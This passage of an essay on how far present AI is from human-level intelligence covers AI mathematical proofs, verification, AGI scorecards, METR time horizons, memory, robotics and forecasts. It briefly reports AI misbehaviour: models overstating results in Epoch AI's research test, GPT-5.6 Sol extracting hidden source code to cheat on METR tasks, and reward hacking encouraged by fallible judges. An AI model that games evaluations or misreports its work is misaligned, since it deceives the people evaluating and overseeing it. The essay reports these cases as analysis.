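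The comparison with Deep Blue is the weakest of the four. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second on hardware built for chess and scored them with a formula people had tuned by hand. By contrast, Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that a typical October result took 1 to 20 million tokens in total. If a proof has 100 steps and each step offers only ten plausible choices, there are 10¹⁰⁰ paths, too many to search by brute force. The model must have been good at choosing which paths to try, as AlphaZero was. It also solved problems across most areas of mathematics, and Claude can write software and answer medical questions too.

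The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster drew the same parallel to make the opposite point. After AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the motion of fluids with a million-dollar prize, Scientific American reported that he called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". He meant that the field would never be the same.

### Proofs that people can't read

Some philosophers would not call such results proofs. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something people can grasp, pass on and learn from. Mathematicians value proofs partly because anyone with the right training can, in principle, go through the argument and see for themselves that it holds. A person who believes the Riemann hypothesis because several programs accepted 17 million lines of code is relying on the programs and the people who built them, and knows that the hypothesis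 is true without knowing why.

This is a good account of what mathematicians want, and many of them agree. Aaronson expects them to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he adds that people who understood the new ideas in OpenAI's papers could use them for all sorts of other things.

But that argument is about a proof's value to people, while the range claim is about what a system can find. A system can find a correct proof without explaining it in a way people can follow, however frustrating that is for mathematicians. An unreadable proof is also poor evidence that the model was imitating human mathematics, since people don't write like that. And the proof may not stay unreadable. Within two days, Rubinstein had used three AI systems to help draft a 265-page guide in the style of classical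 number theory, though it is unfinished and relies on thirteen statements it doesn't yet prove. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the argument's 14 main components and locates nearly all the difficulty in a single estimate about primes.

Nearly all of AI's successes in mathematics answer questions that people had already stated precisely, which leaves a gap in the evidence. The mathematician David Bessis describes a different kind of work in *The fall of the theorem economy*. The hard part of his best idea was sensing that something like the theorem should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express, rather than proving it or writing it down. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which introduces a set of unsolved problems for testing AI, similarly warns that solving well-defined questions is only part of mathematical research. A list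 of open problems can't measure the rest, because someone has to do that work before a problem can be listed.

### Research without a quick check

Outside mathematics, AI's record as a researcher is much weaker. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models could invent a method for training neural networks that worked as well as a recent human-designed method they hadn't seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

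In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The agents fell short on tasks that required judgement, such as deciding what would count as a convincing answer.

OpenAI's figures cover many more tasks, though much smaller ones. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The AI industry has produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, yet OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of these short tasks.

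Part of the explanation is that people judge success in mathematics differently from success in assigned work. A model that fails at 94% of the problems in mathematics can still make history by solving the rest, while an employee who finishes only 46% of the assigned work creates problems for colleagues. Epoch AI's test is also harsh, because it compares the models with a human method that had already succeeded. Most human researchers would also fail to match that method in one try. Both outside studies tested released models, while the famous proofs came mostly from internal ones. Two questions and one training method are also a small sample.

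These allowances narrow the gap but don't close it. Nobody has reported an AI system producing the equivalent of hundreds of solved problems in a field where the only test of an idea is a slow experiment or an expert's opinion.

### What a reliable check makes possible

A reliable check lets a model succeed even when most of its attempts are wrong. In the earlier example of a 100-step proof, a model that gets each step right only 5% of the time has virtually no chance of completing the proof in one go. If a checker tests each step and the model retries until it is correct, the model needs an average of 20 attempts per step, or 2,000 in all, which takes little compute. A checker can pick out a single right answer among any number of wrong ones, whereas voting, the method that solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle, needs right answers to be common.

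The checker has to be very good, though, and the harder the problem, the better it has to be. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and also accepts a few wrong ones by mistake. The chance that an accepted answer is right is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of the model's answers that are right and f is the share of wrong answers that get past the judge.

| Share of answers that are right | Perfect judge | Judge fooled by 1% of wrong answers | Judge fooled by 10% |
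|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 99% | 91% |
| 5% | 100% | 84% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 9% | 1% |

An unreliable checker does little harm on easy problems. But when only one answer in a thousand is right, a checker that rejects 99% of the wrong ones still approves about ten wrong answers for every right one, and making more attempts doesn't improve the ratio. Lean is close to a perfect checker, but a panel of experts reading research proposals probably approves far more than 1% of the bad ones.

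In training, the model learns to imitate every answer the judge accepts. With a perfect judge, training can start from a success rate of 0.1%. Progress is slow at first, but each round makes the next one easier, as in AlphaZero. At the same success rate, the fallible judge gives most of the rewards to answers that only look right, which encourages reward hacking. One would expect such training to produce overstated write-ups like those in Epoch AI's test, though nobody has shown that it caused them.

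The time and computing a check takes matter more than whether the check exists in principle. Epoch AI's task had a clear measure of success, which was whether a training method improved a network. But each attempt meant training a network, so the models could make only a few attempts, and a small improvement can be hard to tell from chance. Ease of checking doesn't explain all the differences in performance either. In OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users, although a developer can test code.

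### How the range claim should be restated

The range claim is false if "close to the training data" means close to an answer that someone has already written down, because no one had written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. (Alessandro Masullo has a 940-page manuscript on a separate approach, but by his own account it is far from ready.) The claim may well be true of most of these results if "close" means that a solution uses methods which appear somewhere in the training data, but then it limits very little, since known methods were enough for a third of the best-known open problems.

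Present AI can go far beyond what people have found in fields where its training covers the basic methods and it can test many attempts quickly and reliably. Where tests are slow or depend on judgement, it still does best on work that resembles what people have already done. Chollet and colleagues said something similar about AI reasoning after the 2025 ARC competition, but they assumed that human reasoning is free of such limits.

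The restated claim describes how developers train models now, and it could turn out to be wrong. If it is right, for example, agents with a small budget for experiments will remain much worse at inventing training methods than at proving theorems. OpenAI's success rate doubled between March and October, which suggests that AI is improving at short research tasks, at least.

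## How to judge the distance to human-level intelligence

By late 2026, a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, but OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the short research tasks that staff gave them. Such systems are hard to place on a single scale from a pocket calculator to a person. Whether present AI is far from human-level intelligence (the distance claim) depends on how people measure the distance and how hard the remaining gaps are to close. In much of the public argument, people skip both questions and infer the distance from a single fact about the systems.

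### Four inferences that often fail

A system made of simple parts can do complex things. Keller and Eisenmann point out that computer hardware consists of logic gates that each follow easily understood rules. One kind, called NAND, outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1, and otherwise outputs 1. Engineers can build any digital circuit from NAND gates, including one that forecasts the weather. Critics often argue that a language model can't get very far because it only multiplies numbers and predicts tokens, but the same reasoning would imply that computers can't either. We can infer a low limit from a mechanism if someone can prove what it can't do, as with a one-layer network without bends, which can only draw flat boundaries. There is no accepted proof of that kind for a language model that writes out its reasoning and runs code.

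A high test score is weaker evidence of general ability in a model than in a person, though enthusiasts often infer general ability from it. It is fairly good evidence in people because those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that AI couldn't yet do its staff's jobs (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Newer models didn't change the result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of test results, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

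A score can also be too high because the model cheated. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed an expected answer. It cheated so often that its score depended heavily on how METR counted the attempts where it cheated.

The opposite mistake is to infer from one failure that a model lacks an ability. In 2024, chatbots became notorious for answering that "strawberry" contains two r's, and many people concluded that the models couldn't count. But a language model receives tokens instead of letters, so the spelling isn't directly in its input. If it first wrote the word out letter by letter, it usually counted correctly. Even a real weakness may not last long. According to Mantell and Stewart, in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning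 over 90% of games at the basic difficulty level.

Fast progress doesn't show that the goal is near, either. In 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the taxi company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. Prototypes already handled ordinary traffic well. But a car without a driver also has to deal with rare situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and these took much longer to master. In 2021 people still drove nearly all of Lyft's cars.

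### Levels and scorecards

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale instead of a single threshold in *Levels of AGI* (2023). An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one ranks in the top 10% of skilled adults, a "virtuoso" one ranks in the top 1%, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. They rated narrow and general systems separately, classing AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman at a narrow task and ChatGPT as an emerging general system.

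This separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can do, but it is hard to assign a single level for all mental work to a model whose abilities are so uneven. The same model might be superhuman at finding proofs and only emerging at choosing what to work on.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten kinds of mental ability separately, each worth up to 10 points out of a total of 100. The abilities come from a theory that underlies most modern intelligence tests.

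| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's total was more than twice GPT-4's, but neither model scored anything for storing new memories. The total can hide such a gap, because a system with full marks for the other nine abilities would score 90% even if it forgot every conversation. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) questions whether a system with no lasting memory should count as generally intelligent, however many points it earns elsewhere.

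*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the simple average. One familiar alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. It gives the forgetful system 0%. But if the system's memory score rose from 0% to 1%, the geometric mean would jump to 63%, although the system's memory would still be almost useless. The separate scores are more informative than either average.

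*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits Hendrycks and colleagues with basing their definition on abilities that psychologists had already identified, so that nobody can make a system pass by choosing abilities it is good at. It also points out that the definition doesn't specify whether answering well when prompted is enough. The tests may not be as informative about machines, because psychologists chose them for studying people. For example, repeating a list of words after a delay is evidence of a person's memory, but a tape recorder can do it perfectly.

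Some researchers think AI has already reached human-level intelligence. In a 2026 *Nature* comment, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued that critics ask too much, because general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field or a humanlike way of learning, and no person meets the first two conditions. But Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus, gave AI a score of zero for storing memories, which is a much larger deficit than falling short of perfection. Supporters of Chen's view could answer that a person who can't form new memories after a brain injury is still intelligent. That is true, but such a person would struggle to learn a new job, and human-level intelligence includes being able to do that. Lasting memory is therefore part of human-level intelligence, although a system might manage with good notes.

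### How long a task a model can finish

METR's best-known measure is more practical. It compares a model's success at a task with the time the task takes a person. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If H is 40 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person 10 hours, but it reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person about 24 minutes.

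*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes and found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By 2026 the tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On November 20, 2026, it published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a working year, or 2,000 hours, in about 20 months.

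The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that large equals about four months of progress at the current rate.

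The meaning of a doubling is less clear. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth may have come from this range, where longer tasks are barely harder.

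In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns against taking the measure to show how soon AI will replace workers, as readers often do. The human times come from people new to the task, and someone who knows the project would be faster. The tasks also come with clear instructions, and a program can check most results. Models do much worse when people judge whether the work as a whole is good enough to use.

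The November update therefore includes tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below" it for models a year earlier. There are too few such tasks to calculate a doubling time for judgement.

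Forecasters have also underestimated the trend. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the best horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours and her forecast already looked much too low, as she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). The November result, tasks of a working week, is about equal to her upper figure of 40 hours.

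### Learning that lasts

A new employee usually becomes more useful over the first six months, but a language model's weights stay fixed after release, so it improves with experience only through what its harness stores. An agent that reads and writes 100 tokens a second would fill a million-token input in under three hours, after which the harness has to summarise or drop something.

Models got much better at taking notes in 2026. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, the best score for a model that could keep its notes but not its earlier reasoning rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in December. Developers also release new models often, so a model's general knowledge may be only a few months out of date. But notes work best for facts and plans that someone can write down. Someone who spends a year editing a magazine also develops a feel for which articles will work, and may not be able to explain it.

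Updating the weights after every conversation can destroy what a network has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The tiny network that learned to turn 2 into 3 needed two weights whose product was 1.5. If it then trains only on an example that turns 4 into 10, the product becomes 2.5, and the network turns 2 into 5 instead of 3. A larger network can fit both examples, but the gradient for the new one doesn't account for the old one.

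In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger and colleagues had a model write its own study material from a passage and then train on it. The model then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it again, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as the model studied more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

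Researchers disagree about how fundamental the problem is. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026 that giving models much longer inputs is an engineering problem and might be enough for much on-the-job learning. Richard Sutton told Patel in 2025 that systems need to learn continually from their own experience, and that language models are the wrong foundation for this. The improvement in note-taking supports Amodei's position for work that people can document, but it is much weaker evidence about skills that take months of practice.

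### Learning from little data

Children learn language from far fewer words than language models do. Alex Warstadt and colleagues, who ran a 2023 competition called the BabyLM Challenge, estimated that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by age 13. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 110,000 times as many.

Comparing children and language models by the number of words they learn from exaggerates the gap between them. Children also learn from seeing, touching and talking to people, and evolution shaped their brains beforehand. The model also learns much more than a child does, including dozens of languages and most of the facts in an encyclopedia. In the BabyLM Challenge's language tests, the best small models, trained on at most 100 million words, outperformed some models trained on trillions. A large model therefore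 probably uses much of its data to learn about the world rather than grammar.

Models already learn quickly from what is in their input. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on nearly all levels of the ARC-AGI-3 games, though nobody knows how much its earlier training had prepared it. Models learn inefficiently mainly during pretraining, when a fact may have to appear many times before the weights store it reliably. For subjects with plenty of text, developers can make up for this by using more computing power. The inefficiency matters more where data is scarce, such as in a small company with 30 past cases or a new branch of science.

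Sutskever thinks it is a fundamental problem that models generalise poorly compared with people, which suggests a missing principle. Engineers who expect better data and more varied training to be enough can point to how quickly models have improved at learning from material in their input. Neither side has shown how to train a model to an adult's range of abilities using only as much data as a child receives.

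### Reliability over long work

A 50% chance of success is useful when somebody can check the result quickly, but it is too low for paying invoices or prescribing drugs. METR also reports horizons at 80%, which have grown at a similar rate to the 50% horizons. It doesn't report them at 99%, because that would require many more very short tasks and almost no errors in the tests.

Repeated attempts help less than one might expect. METR tested a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to the agent's horizon. The agent always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone delegating such work may benefit more from knowing which kind of task it is than from running the agent five times.

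Models do much worse at real work than at test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on the tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google give their models. The estimated length of tasks that models could do with 80% success was 33 times the real length at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. Faisal puts the real task lengths at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The length at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would suggest.

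These figures probably make the models look worse than they are. METR's tasks have known solutions, while some tasks that staff assign may be impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. If a fifth of the assigned tasks are, no system can succeed at more than 80% overall, and even an excellent system would have a very short horizon at 80% success. To measure the gap fairly, the companies would have to give the same assignments to people with the same information as the model. Still, impossible tasks can't easily explain why progress at real work was slower, unless such tasks became more common.

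Occasional slips look like an engineering problem. Voting between repeated answers solved a million-move puzzle without an error, and programs can check code or proofs. But the consistent failures of the GPT-5 agent need a different remedy, because repeating a wrong approach doesn't correct it. Marcus thinks the remedy is explicit symbolic reasoning. Developers have relied more on reinforcement learning and on agents that check one another's work, with the best results where a program can test for success.

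### Physical skill

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its motors and sensors. By their definition, a system could score 100% without being able to tie a shoelace. The choice makes sense for office work, but much of what people do, such as nursing, plumbing and laboratory science, requires both thought and skilled hands.

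Robots improved quickly at some of these skills. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, reported in November 2025 that letting its model learn from its own attempts and from human corrections roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks and more than doubled the speed. The tasks included making espresso and folding laundry in real homes. In April 2026, a humanoid robot built by the phone maker Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in just over 50 minutes, faster than the human world record. Running is easier to engineer than household work, though, because strides vary much less than piles of laundry do.

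Practice is also slow for robots. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million solutions during reinforcement learning. At one minute per attempt, a single robot would need about ten years to make as many attempts. Companies can run many robots at once or have them practise in simulation, but simulators poorly reproduce soft objects such as cloth and the feel of a loose screw.

Many robotics companies attribute robots' limitations to a shortage of data, which would make the problem an expensive engineering one. LeCun thinks robots need a different kind of model, one that predicts the consequences of actions in the physical world. A good test would be whether a robot succeeds in homes it has never entered, because a company can collect plenty of data in a few homes but not in all of them.

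### What forecasters disagree about

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who co-wrote *Levels of AGI*, gave a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in November 2026. He means a system that can do the kinds of mental tasks people typically can. He had predicted a date of about 2028 since 2011, because he expected computing power and data to keep growing exponentially. His co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to *The Free Press Journal* in October 2026, but his definition is more demanding. Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could work out general relativity. Hardly any human could do that, so a system could meet Legg's definition years before it met Hassabis's.

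OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives a narrower target, which is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also announces that the company has built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks under human direction. Such an intern can do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, but may still fail at many shorter ones.

Marcus and LeCun think these plans build on the wrong kind of system. They are right that today's systems have gaps in memory, reliability and physical skill. But both have underestimated how much training and tools could improve language models, so a gap in today's systems is weak evidence that the next ones will have it too.

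Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagree with the short forecasts in another way. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. A hospital with an excellent diagnostic system, for example, still has to decide who is responsible for its errors, retrain staff and connect it to patients' records. Their argument is compatible with Legg's forecast, because a capable system can exist for years before most organisations have adapted to it.

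The evidence doesn't justify confidence in either a short or a long wait. Forecasts of a short wait are supported mostly by tasks whose results can be checked quickly, while forecasts of a long wait assume that the methods that have closed some gaps will fail on at least one other. Horizons on the work that companies assign would be especially informative. If they began to double every few months, the short forecasts would look much stronger. If they stayed at minutes while horizons on tests grew to months, the view that something important is missing would look much stronger.

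### Why the distance matters less for some risks

The harm an AI system can do depends on its abilities and the circumstances, whether or not the process inside it is called pattern recognition. A program that finds a way into a hospital's network is dangerous even if it found the weakness by recombining known methods. A system also does not have to match people at everything to be dangerous. One with no physical skill and no lasting memory could still write convincing fraudulent messages to a million people.

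Overrating AI also causes harm, because people stop checking its output. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The text looked like competent legal work, and one of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real.

Unreliability can be a serious obstacle for an honest user who needs every attempt to succeed, but a minor one for an attacker who needs only one success. Suppose an agent gets 95% of payments right, and its errors are independent. The chance that it processes 100 payments without a mistake is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Suppose another agent succeeds at only 5% of its attempts to break into a computer system. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 99.4% chance of getting in at least once. AI could therefore be too unreliable to run a company's accounts and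 still threaten the company's security.
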